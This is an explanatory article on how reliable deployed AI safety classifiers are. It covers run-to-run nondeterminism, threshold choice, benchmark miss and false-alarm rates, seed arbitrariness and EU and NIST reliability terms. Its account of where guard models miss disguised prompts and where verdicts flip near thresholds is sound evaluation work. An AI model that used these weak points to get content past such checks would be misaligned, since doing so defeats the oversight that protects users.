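# Reproducibility and Robustness of Deployed AI Safety Classifiers

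## What a safety classifier does, and four ways to call it reliable

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless so that an AI system can block harmful text. Companies that build products on large language models use these classifiers, also called guard models or guardrails, to check the prompts users send and the responses the main model writes. They add this separate check because models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes fail to do so, and a classifier can catch some of those failures.

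Operators, auditors and regulators want a safety classifier to be reliable, but "reliable" can refer to several properties. A classifier may consistently return the same wrong verdict on a message. It may also do well on ordinary messages but misclassify one that someone has reworded. Each property has its own formula, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

### From message to action

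Suppose a user asks a household assistant which cleaning products never to mix. A program called the tokenizer splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The classifier's neural network turns these numbers into vectors and passes them through a stack of layers, which update each token's vector based on the others. The result is an embedding, a single list of numbers, often several thousand long, that represents the whole message. The later steps use only the embedding, so they cannot recover anything it omits.

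A final layer reduces the embedding to a score. In the simplest design it multiplies each number in the embedding h by a learned weight from a list w, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

If the sum for the cleaning question is −1.4, the score is about 0.20. Suppose the operator has set the threshold at 0.5. The score is below that, so the verdict is "pass" and the message goes to the main model. With a threshold of 0.15, the same message would be flagged. The operator separately chooses whether to refuse a flagged request, send it to a human reviewer, or just log it.

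Many guard models are small language models that output their verdict as a word. Their score is the probability of the word "unsafe" relative to "safe", so an operator who takes the likelier word is using a threshold of 0.5. Some models have more than two labels. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the Chinese developer Qwen, has a middle label for controversial content. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 classifiers from 17 developers, ran Qwen3Guard in a strict mode that counts the middle label as harmful. A looser mode would have counted some of the same outputs as safe.

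A classifier sometimes fails to return a usable verdict. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b gave a usable answer on an average of 1,124 out of 1,400 prompts in that benchmark; the remaining replies were refusals, errors or text that the test software could not parse. Waibl and colleagues left these cases out of their rates, but an operator must decide whether to block a message that gets no verdict or let it through.

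### The kinds in use, and where they sit

Some safety classifiers are models trained only to judge whether a text is harmful, such as Google's ShieldGemma-2B and Meta's Llama Guard 4. The smallest of these run in a few hundredths of a second. Others are general language models, such as GPT or Claude models, prompted to make the same judgment. Waibl and colleagues found that the best systems of both types performed about equally on undisguised harmful requests and responses, detecting 93–96% of them. The median trained classifier was about five times faster than the median prompted model.

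Another design calculates a score from the main model's internal activations, the numbers that model already computes while processing a conversation. It needs no second pass over the text and adds little computation, but only someone with access to the main model's internals can build it. *BELLS-O* covers classifiers that customers can attach to their own products. It excludes those that a provider runs only around its own models, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, so its rates don't show how well those perform.

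An input classifier checks the prompt before it reaches the main model and can block it immediately. An output classifier checks the response, which may reveal harm that the prompt did not, but the main model has to generate the response first. Some classifiers perform quite differently in the two positions, so a figure for one position does not carry over to the other. Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted as a judge, detected 64.6% of the harmful prompts in *BELLS-O* and 92.1% of the harmful responses. The false-alarm rate of Mistral's small model ministral-3b rose from 1.7% on prompts to 6.9% on responses.

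### Four definitions

In the formulas, x is an input, y(x) is its correct label and V(x) is the classifier's verdict. The same input can get different verdicts on different runs, for numerical reasons among others, so P is the probability over runs.

**Reproducibility** is the same verdict for the identical input, whenever and on whatever hardware it is run, with the model version unchanged. For two independent runs,

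reproducibility(x) = P[V₁(x) = V₂(x)],

and the figure for a classifier is the average over many inputs. To estimate it, a tester runs each input several times and counts the pairs of runs that agree. If four runs out of five end in a flag and one in a pass, six of the ten possible pairs agree, which gives 60%. Nobody needs to know the correct label for this, so reproducibility is cheap to measure. For the same reason it carries no information about correctness.

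**Accuracy** is how often the verdict matches the correct label on a stated set of inputs:

accuracy = average over x from D of P[V(x) = y(x)],

where D is the distribution from which the inputs come. A change of D changes the accuracy, even if nobody touches the classifier. The single figure also misleads when harm is rare. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that passes everything is 99.9% accurate.

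Testers therefore split accuracy in two. The miss rate m is the share of harmful inputs that pass, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags. If a fraction π of all inputs is harmful, then

accuracy = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)(1 − f).

It is easy to lower either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate if the other is allowed to rise. The commercial classifier Lakera Guard had the lowest miss rate in *BELLS-O* on prompts built to slip past safeguards, 4.7%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts written in the same style. Small test sets also make the measured rates less certain. Several classifiers flagged none of the benchmark's 300 plainly harmless prompts, but Waibl and colleagues calculate that this result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless messages a day would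 wrongly flag 13,000 of them.

A related measure, ROC-AUC, uses the classifier's scores without applying a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. A classifier can order inputs perfectly and still misclassify them if the threshold is wrong. If every harmful input scored 0.3 and every harmless one 0.1, the ROC-AUC would be 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would let every harmful input through.

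**Consistency under rewording** is the same verdict for different texts that mean the same. If R(x) is a collection of rewordings of x, then

consistency = average over x, and over x′ from R(x), of P[V(x′) = V(x)].

The formula again contains no correct label, though someone has to judge that the rewordings really do keep the meaning.

**Adversarial robustness** is a correct verdict on inputs that someone has chosen in order to deceive the classifier. The average over rewordings gives way to a minimum:

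robustness = average over x of the minimum, over x′ in S(x), of P[V(x′) = y(x)].

S(x) is the set of changes that the tester permits, none of which alter the correct label. Using the minimum instead of the average can change the result greatly. If a classifier flags a harmful message and 999 of its 1,000 rewordings, its consistency for that message is 99.9%. If those rewordings are also the permitted changes, its robustness for that message is zero, because an attacker needs only the one that passes. Testers can rarely try every member of S(x), so failing to find an input that deceives the classifier doesn't prove that none exists.

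### How the properties come apart

A classifier that passes every message is perfectly reproducible and perfectly consistent under rewording, but it misses every harmful message. One that flags only exact matches to a stored list of known harmful texts is also perfectly reproducible. It is perfectly accurate on a test set drawn from that list, but it misses those texts once they are reworded.

The properties depend on each other only to a limited extent. When S(x) includes the unchanged input, robustness cannot exceed accuracy on the same inputs, because the classifier's worst result across S(x) cannot be better than its result on the unchanged input. But a classifier with high accuracy can still have low robustness.

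Reproducibility and correctness can move in opposite directions. If a classifier flags a harmful input with probability p on each independent run, the probability that two runs agree, either both flagging it or both passing it, is p² + (1 − p)².

| Probability p of a flag on each run | Two runs agree | Verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 90% |
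| 0.95 | 90.5% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A classifier that is right on one run in twenty (p = 0.05) produces matching verdicts more often than one that is right on nine in ten (p = 0.9). The formula also gives the same agreement for p and 1 − p, so an agreement of 90.5% fits a classifier that is right 5% of the time as well as one that is right 95% of the time. No number of further repeats without labels would show which of the two a tester has.

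Real classifiers come close to these extremes. Waibl and colleagues ran their test of undisguised content five times. ShieldGemma-2B detected 18.3% of the 1,100 harmful prompts and Qwen3Guard-8B detected 94.9%. The spread across the five runs rounded to ±0.0 points for both, so steadiness alone does not distinguish them.

The ±0.0 describes only the overall rate, which can stay the same while individual verdicts change. Two classifiers in the same benchmark, ministral-3b and PolyGuard-Qwen, both detected 92.9% of the harmful prompts but disagreed on 91 of them. One caught 46 that the other missed, and missed 45 that the other caught. Runs of a single classifier are unlikely to differ that much under the settings used here, but only a prompt-by-prompt comparison would rule this out. ShieldGemma-2B's detection rate was also 6.5 points higher in a single run about six months earlier. The five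 runs could not reveal that difference because they all used the same set-up.

### What reproducibility is good for

Reproducibility is still useful for audits and appeals. An auditor who wants to know why a system blocked a message last March can rerun the logged message, but this only helps if the old version of the classifier still gives the logged verdict. When a user contests a block, the reviewer has to know whether the classifier would block that message from anyone or blocked it by chance on one run.

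Repeatable verdicts also help engineers. A miss that appears on one run in ten is hard to debug, because a pass after the repair may be due to chance. Chance also makes versions harder to compare. Suppose a new version changes the verdict on 20 of 1,000 test messages. If the old version gives different verdicts on 15 of them when run twice, most of the apparent difference may be noise. When Waibl and colleagues compared the leading classifiers on undisguised content, they guarded against this by checking that each statistical comparison came out the same way in all five repetitions.

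### Reliability in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is the closest European law comes to a reliability requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Paragraph 4 requires the systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter a system's outputs and mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake.

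The article thus separates accuracy from resilience and divides resilience by cause. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read "robustness" as protection against unintended causes and "cybersecurity" as protection against deliberate ones, and they place attempts to bypass a language model's safety limits closer to cybersecurity. They also read the wording as slightly stricter for unintended causes, since a provider has more control over these. The division is hard to apply to a safety classifier, because an innocent user and an attacker can send the same odd sentence and the classifier receives no information about intent beyond the text.

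Article 15 has no separate term for reproducibility. The closest word is "consistently", which the Act does not define, as Nolte and colleagues point out. They suggest it could mean that some performance measure varies little over time. On that reading, a classifier could meet the requirement even if its verdicts on individual inputs changed from run to run, as long as the overall measure stayed steady. The level of performance must also be appropriate, so a consistently poor classifier would not qualify.

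Most safety classifiers fall outside Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems. These are systems that pose a significant risk in listed areas such as education, employment or law enforcement, and systems that are themselves products covered by certain EU laws, such as medical devices, machinery and toys, or safety components of such products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, now defines a safety component partly by its purpose of preventing or mitigating risks to the health and safety of people or property. A filter against instructions for self-harm arguably fits that definition, so it could come under Article 15 if it were built into a talking toy, but ordinarily not if it were used with a general chatbot. The duties do not begin until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products,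 according to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope.

Another part of the amended Act will affect classifiers sooner. From 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not intended for this if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. In the recitals of the amending regulation, the European Union lists prompt guardrails and content classification among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or make it sufficiently unlikely, taking foreseeable circumvention into account. This standard is much closer to requiring a low miss rate under attack than to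 requiring a stable verdict.

### Reliability in the NIST framework

In the United States, the usual reference is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023 and is now revising. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines accuracy as closeness to the true values. NIST adds that developers should always pair an accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use. Reliability is a system's ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", which can include rewordings, although NIST does not mention them.

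NIST treats attacks mainly under a separate heading, "secure and resilient", where it lists adversarial examples as a common security concern. It separates security from robustness less sharply than Article 15 does, because it relates resilience to robustness and extends resilience to adversarial use. Reproducibility again has no entry of its own, though the framework's first draft came close to giving it one by explaining reliability as whether a model "consistently generates the same results" within acceptable statistical error. The classifier that passes everything would have been reliable under that draft but is not under the final text, because it does not perform as required.

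International standards relate the terms in yet another way. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, treats robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability, according to a draft standard on the robustness of neural networks. A supplier who advertises a "reliable" guard model may therefore mean that it gives the same results, as in the draft framework, that it performs as required, as in the final framework, or that it has a quality that includes robustness. A buyer has to ask which of these the supplier measured, and on what inputs.

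## Why an identical input can get a different verdict

A live safety classifier often doesn't give the same message exactly the same score every time, even though its weights are fixed. Some classifiers sample their answers at random. Rounding can also change the score, because it depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers, and that order varies with server load and hardware type. Providers also change the model or the software around it, sometimes without telling customers. Most of these effects are too small to change a verdict, and a short calculation identifies the messages whose verdict rounding can change.

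### Drawing the answer at random

A guard model that writes its verdict as a word first computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. If only the words "unsafe" and "safe" are in play, with logits u and s, the probability of "unsafe" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−((u − s)/T)),

where T is a setting called the temperature. The software can then draw a word at random according to these probabilities. Suppose p is 0.8 at a temperature of 1. The model flags the message on four runs in five, and two runs agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). At a temperature of 0.5, p rises to 0.94 and agreement to 89%. By convention, a temperature of 0 means that the software always takes the likeliest word, so this message would get a flag every time.

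*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs of a safety benchmark on the same chat models at a temperature of 0.7. Random sampling changed the results enough that a researcher who ran the benchmark only once might have drawn a different conclusion. A guard model that samples its verdicts, as these chat models sampled their answers, has the same problem.

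An operator can keep the random draw and still make it repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that this works only if the model, its input and the other settings also stay the same. The seed doesn't fix the probabilities behind the draw, which can shift on a server that someone else runs. Hydari and Iqbal also warn that the same request can reach the model as a different input, because the software around the model may add earlier messages, retrieved documents or policy text. To rerun a verdict, an auditor therefore needs the whole text that reached the classifier.

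Setting the temperature to 0 makes a classifier's verdicts more repeatable by removing the random draw, but it can also make the classifier miss more harmful prompts. Waibl and colleagues attribute the 6.5-point fall in ShieldGemma-2B's detection rate to an explicit temperature of 0 in the five later runs of *BELLS-O*. The likely mechanism is that if the model gives a harmful prompt a 30% probability of being unsafe, random drawing flags it on three runs in ten, while a temperature of 0 never flags it.

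### Sums that depend on their order

Classifiers that compute a score directly from the embedding don't sample randomly, but their scores can still vary slightly because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models, keeps only two to three significant decimal digits. The next number it can store after 1 is 1.0078125, so it rounds anything in between.

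*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the total of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043. Adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which is slightly more than halfway from 1 to 1.0078125, the next number BF16 can represent, so the computer rounds up. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it rounds 1.0016 down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which it also rounds down to 1.

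The 32-bit format FP32 gives the same total for both orders in this case. Its extra digits make rounding errors much smaller but don't eliminate them. With 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order of addition still changes the last binary digits of the total.

A classifier's score depends on many such sums. The last layer adds several thousand products, one for each number in the embedding, and the earlier layers contain far more sums. Changing the order of addition can therefore slightly alter the embedding and the score.

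### How other people's requests change the order

Rounding errors would be the same in every run if the computer always added numbers in the same order. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued that the order varies mainly because of the load on the server. They disputed a common explanation, that the many parallel units of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. According to their post, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), a typical pass through a language model usually contains no operation whose result depends on the finishing order.

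A server processes requests in batches because a GPU works more efficiently that way, and the size of each batch depends on how many people are using the service. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes how batch size changes the arithmetic. A small batch would leave parts of the GPU idle, so the software may split one long sum into several pieces, compute them at the same time and then add the partial totals. A larger batch provides enough work for the whole GPU, so the software may leave the sum in one piece. The additions then happen in a different order and round differently.

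Only the size of the batch affects the result, not the text of the other requests. For a given size, the standard operations usually return the same result each time. But a user cannot control the size, because it depends on how many other people are sending messages. Thinking Machines Lab calls a computation batch-invariant if each request gets the same result whatever the batch size. Ordinary GPU software is not batch-invariant, and according to the lab's post, services running on other kinds of processor have the same problem.

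The effect is easiest to see in long texts. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the post, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs, and that all the outputs matched after a switch to batch-invariant computation. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then under a varying load. The first few hundred tokens were typically identical, and some outputs matched for all 512 tokens. But once a single token differed, the two versions soon had little in common, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it.

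When a guard model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, rounding can change the output at hundreds of points, rather than at only one as with a one-word verdict. One changed word early on can change the reasoning that follows.

### Hardware and number formats

Yuan and colleagues ran the same four models in 12 configurations to test how much the set-up matters. The configurations combined two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two numbers of GPUs (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The models always chose the most likely token. Two of them were reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

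| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

FP16, another 16-bit format with slightly more precision than BF16, usually reduced the variation, but not for every model. FP32 removed it on AIME'24 and left at most 0.37 points on two larger benchmarks of mathematics and programming. The BF16 figures are large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points.

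Yuan and colleagues also looked at where two runs diverged. In one example, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead. These experiments did not involve safety classifiers, and most guard models write far less than a reasoning model does. But a verdict can change in the same way if "safe" and "unsafe" have nearly equal probabilities.

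### When the noise can flip a verdict

How close a score must be to the threshold for the verdict to change depends on the size of the noise. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise by running the same prompts 50 times alongside varying other requests, on four types of GPU. For about 90% of the token probabilities recorded, the highest and lowest values differed by less than 0.01%. For about 1%, the gap reached 5%. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, and the significant changes occurred between about 0.2 and 0.8. Larger batches produced more noise, but the type of GPU and the size of the model made little difference.

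This pattern follows from the formula for the score. Let z be the sum w·h + b from which the classifier computes it, or u − s for a guard model that answers with a word. Fu and colleagues found that rounding disturbs logits by similar amounts whether the resulting probability is high or low. If a small disturbance changes z by δ, the score s changes by about

s(1 − s) × δ.

A score of 0.5 changes by a quarter of δ and a score of 0.01 by about a hundredth of δ, so scores near 0 or 1 barely change.

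Now suppose that rounding never moves z by more than δ from its exact value z*. The classifier flags a message if z lies above z_t = ln(t / (1 − t)), where t is the threshold. If z* is more than δ above z_t, even the most unfavourable rounding leaves z above it, and every run ends in a flag. If z* is more than δ below z_t, every run ends in a pass. The verdict can flip only if

|z* − z_t| ≤ δ.

The verdict can flip only if noise can move the score by more than its distance from the threshold. Even then, it may not flip, because the rounding may push the score the same way each time.

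Take the question about cleaning products from the previous section, for which z was −1.4 and the score about 0.20. Assume that the noise in z is at most 0.05. Then z stays between −1.45 and −1.35, and the score between 0.190 and 0.206. With a threshold of 0.5, the message passes on every run, and with a threshold of 0.15 the classifier always flags it. With a threshold of 0.20, the same user could get an answer in the morning and a refusal in the afternoon, when the server is busier. (The assumed noise is not extreme. Around a score of 0.5, the 5% gaps that Fu and colleagues found correspond to changes in z of about 0.1 in either direction.)

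The same reasoning gives a lower bound on a classifier's reproducibility. Let q be the share of messages whose scores lie close enough to the threshold for the verdict to flip. All other messages get the same verdict every time. If a message that can flip is flagged with probability p, two independent runs agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. Reproducibility over all messages is therefore at least 1 − q/2, or 99.9% when q is 0.2%. At that q, a service with a million messages a day would still have 2,000 whose verdict might depend on the load.

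An operator can estimate q from a single run by counting the scores near the threshold, as Fu and colleagues suggest for token probabilities in general. The limit does not hold for a guard model that reasons in writing before its verdict, because a changed word in the reasoning can change z by much more than the rounding did.

### Five runs of the same test

*BELLS-O*, published in June 2026, shows how much actual safety classifiers vary. Of its 33 systems, 24 judged the undisguised prompts, which include 1,100 harmful examples split equally among 11 kinds of harm. All but one of these 24 also judged 1,300 prompt-response pairs. Waibl and colleagues ran both tests five times, though usage limits meant fewer repetitions for two commercial services. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed it, but OpenAI's GPT-5 models ran with their default random sampling.

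Accuracy varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.74 points for every classifier tested five times. OpenAI's moderation service, omni-moderation, detected 74.1% of the harmful prompts, with a spread of ±0.1 points. It missed about 285 of the 1,100 prompts, typically varying by about one between runs. Its result for harmful responses was 69.9%, with a spread that rounded to zero.

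The misses also follow a pattern that rounding noise would not produce. Omni-moderation caught 80.6% of the harmful prompts that the researchers generated with a language model, but only 62.0% of those they wrote by hand. For every classifier, the uncertainty from the limited number of prompts was larger than the spread between runs. For omni-moderation, that uncertainty range was 71.4% to 76.6%. A more precise figure would require more prompts, since further repeats would add very little.

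Verdicts on a live service may vary more than this. The researchers left out borderline prompts, which are the most likely to score near the threshold. They ran all their self-hosted classifiers on a single A100 GPU with a fixed batch size of 512, so the five repetitions did not include the changes in hardware and load that Yuan and colleagues studied. For prompts built to slip past safeguards, they ran the test only once and did not set the temperature. Waibl and colleagues warn that verdicts on such prompts may vary more, since these prompts tend to lie closer to the boundary between verdicts.

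One model, gpt-oss-20b, was unstable even under these conditions. The number of prompts on which it returned no usable verdict varied between 260 and 299 from run to run, although the temperature was always 0. If the operator blocks prompts that get no usable verdict, some prompts will be blocked in one run and answered in another.

### What changed in six months

Waibl and colleagues also compared the new detection rates with those from a single run about six months earlier. Among classifiers with an earlier result, the rate had changed by no more than two percentage points for 17 of 22 on prompts and 16 of 22 on responses. The table shows some of the prompt results, with changes in percentage points.

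| Classifier | Harmful prompts detected | Spread over five runs | Change in about six months | Cause according to Waibl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation | 74.1% | ±0.1 | +0.1 | |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 94.9% | ±0.0 | +0.4 | |
| ThinkGuard | 86.8% | ±0.2 | +9.0 | how the test software read the answers |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.1% | ±0.3 | +3.9 | how the test software read the answers |
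| ShieldGemma-2B | 18.3% | ±0.0 | −6.5 | temperature set to 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | ±0.6 | −4.3 | unknown, on the provider's side |

Most of the large changes came from the testers' own software. ThinkGuard's score for recognising harm rose nine points because the software had changed how it turned the model's written answers into verdicts. An operator who edits the code that reads a guard model's output can cause a jump of the same size without changing the model.

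The remaining changes happened at the providers. Lakera Guard's detection rate for harmful responses rose by 7.8 percentage points, while its false-alarm rate on prompts rose from 16.0% to 20.3%. Waibl and colleagues think a vendor update is the most likely reason. They could not explain the declines of GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-nano, whose detection rate for harmful prompts fell by 3.0 points. They write that "a pinned model identifier does not pin the serving stack". A customer may request the same model by name while the provider changes the number format, hardware or software that runs it.

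All these figures are net changes, so more individual verdicts may have changed than they show. A customer can count the changes by saving the verdicts on a fixed set of messages, then rerunning those messages after each suspected update and comparing the results.

### What repeatable verdicts cost

The easiest protection against updates is to pin a version, which means requesting one dated release of the model instead of the newest. This works only until the provider withdraws that release. In the months between the two rounds of *BELLS-O*, xAI withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast and Anthropic marked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement. An operator that runs an open-weight classifier on its own servers can keep the same model file, software and type of GPU for as long as it likes, but the classifier's old mistakes also remain, and the operator has to decide on each update itself.

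Calculating with more digits reduces the noise, but running a model entirely in FP32 doubles the memory needed for its weights compared with a 16-bit format. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for the calculations. The additions still happen in a varying order, so the verdict can still flip in very close cases.

Batch-invariant computation goes further by making the GPU add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so a change in load no longer alters the result. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang now offer it. It is slower because the GPU can no longer adapt its method to the amount of work. Gond and colleagues found that it cut the number of tokens SGLang processed per second by 24–36%. In another test, 11 requests ran together and only one needed a repeatable result, but all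 11 had to use the slower method, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

LLM-42, a system that Gond and colleagues built at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, avoids slowing down every request. The model first writes tokens by the usual fast method, with whatever batch size the load produces. After a fixed number of tokens, the system runs them through the same model again in a batch of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If the second pass gives the same tokens, the system releases them to the user. If one differs, the system keeps the text before it, takes the token from the second pass and has the model write the rest again. It also replaces the model's stored intermediate results with those from the second pass, so hidden differences do not carry over into later tokens.

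Customers can choose this checking for individual requests. When one request in 11 used it, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 without any guarantee. When every request used it, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's repeatable mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the eighth. The model had to regenerate up to 11% of the tokens. Checking less often takes less compute per token, but more text is lost when a check fails. The model regenerated about 7% of tokens with 32 tokens between checks, and 46% with 256. All these results come from tests with one 8-billion-parameter model.

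These overheads don't carry over directly to safety classifiers. Gond and colleagues measured models that generate answers of a few hundred tokens, whereas a guard model that replies with one word spends nearly all its time processing the input. For that stage, LLM-42 has no second pass and only avoids mixing requests in arbitrary batches. Their measurements don't show how much overhead this adds for a service that processes millions of short messages.

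If the original verdict came from the fast method, an audit that reruns the message in repeatable mode may get a different verdict in a close case. The operator therefore has to use the repeatable mode for the original verdict too, or store the score along with the verdict. Storing the score adds almost no overhead and lets a reviewer see immediately whether the message was close enough to the threshold for noise to matter.

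### Equally good models that disagree

All these remedies keep one trained model stable, but the same training procedure could have produced a different model. Training usually starts with some random numbers in the network and presents the examples in a random order, both of which depend on a seed. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains that two models trained on the same data can still disagree often, because these random steps can lead to different solutions.

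Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, examined this for toxic speech classifiers, a forerunner of today's guard models. They trained the same small language model 40 times on the same data, changing only the seed. They discarded five models whose error was too high compared with a published model of the same kind, leaving 35 with similar accuracy. For roughly 30% of the texts, at least two of the models gave opposite verdicts. The share also depended on whom a text was about. On one large dataset, it was 38% for statements about race and 20% for misogynistic or misandrist ones.

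The 30% figure includes every text on which even one of the 35 models disagrees with the rest, so it can only rise as researchers train more models. Gomez and colleagues therefore also report how often two models disagree on average. If 34 models flag a text and one passes it, the first measure counts the text in full, while only 5.7% of the pairs disagree about it. Several of the datasets also consist of texts that their makers chose to be hard for such classifiers, which may raise the figure too.

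*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a paper on medical predictions, cites a result that two models trained from different seeds disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. For a classifier with 93% accuracy, that would be about 7% of inputs. In the earlier example of rounding noise, two runs of the same model disagreed on at most 0.1%. If this rule of thumb holds for guard models, the choice of seed affects many more verdicts than server load does.

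Gomez and colleagues compare the situation to a judge who flips a coin, though the developer flips it only once, during training. After that, everyone who sends the same text to the deployed classifier gets the same verdict, so they are at least treated equally. But the only reason the operator can give for the verdict on a disputed text is that the developer deployed the model trained with this seed rather than another.

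Gomez and colleagues found that the models often contradicted each other even on texts about which all the human annotators agreed, so their disagreements are not limited to borderline cases where reasonable people would also differ. On those texts, the seed determined whether the classifier gave the answer the annotators had agreed on.

Developers can reduce the arbitrariness by having several models vote, but they must then run all of them on every message. Keeping a few models they did not deploy and using them only for appeals takes less compute. These models can show whether a verdict depended on the deployed model's seed, which cannot be determined from the deployed model alone. If they split on a contested message, a person has to judge the text, because running the deployed classifier again will not settle the appeal.

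## How a fixed threshold repeats the same errors

Rounding can change a verdict only when the score is close to the threshold, so a classifier repeats its other errors whenever it receives the same message. The number of repeated errors depends on how the operator chose the threshold and on whether current messages resemble the ones used to choose it.

### Choosing a threshold

Many operators keep the threshold at 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, found that this is often a poor choice. Two guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, scored highest on F1 at a threshold of about 0.1. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier detects with the share of its flags that are right.

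A more careful operator collects labelled messages, scores them and uses a rule to choose the threshold. One common rule gives equal weight to the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f, and picks the threshold with the smallest m + f. This is the same as maximizing the Youden index, 1 − m − f. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on formal proofs about classifiers, uses this rule to choose what it calls the optimal threshold.

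An operator can also cap the false alarm rate and accept whatever miss rate results. With 10,000 harmless messages and a cap of 0.1%, the operator sets the threshold so that only the ten highest-scoring messages lie above it.

The reverse approach is to require a certain detection rate and accept the resulting false alarms. Wikimedia's *More better model information and threshold optimizations* describes tools that do this with a service that scores wiki edits. They query the service for the threshold that gives 90% recall (the detection rate). *Beyond Red-Teaming* also tries an extreme version, a "pessimistic" threshold equal to the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the classifier misses none of those examples.

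If the threshold is the lowest score among n known harmful examples, a new harmful message can still score below it. If the new message comes from the same source as the examples, each of the n + 1 messages is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of a miss is 1/(n + 1), or 1% with 99 examples. One harmless text mislabeled as harmful could also pull the threshold almost to zero.

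### Weighing the costs

The remaining rule starts from what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, c_m the cost of a miss and c_f the cost of a false alarm. Passing the message has an expected cost of p × c_m, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_f. Flagging is cheaper when

p × c_m > (1 − p) × c_f,

which rearranges to

p > c_f / (c_f + c_m).

The right-hand side is the threshold that minimises the combined harm from misses and false alarms. If both errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it is 1/11, or about 0.09, and if 99 times as bad, it is 0.01. An operator who keeps 0.5 therefore treats blocking a harmless question and letting a harmful one through as equally bad, perhaps without having decided to.

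The derivation holds only if p is a true probability. A classifier's scores are true probabilities only if it is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 9% of the messages it scores at 0.09 are harmful. Raw scores are rarely calibrated, and scores that are calibrated on one set of messages may not be on another where harm is more or less common.

### When harm is rare

Suppose a service receives one million messages, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Its classifier detects 90% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. It therefore catches 900 harmful messages, misses 100, and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags, or 8.3%, are correct.

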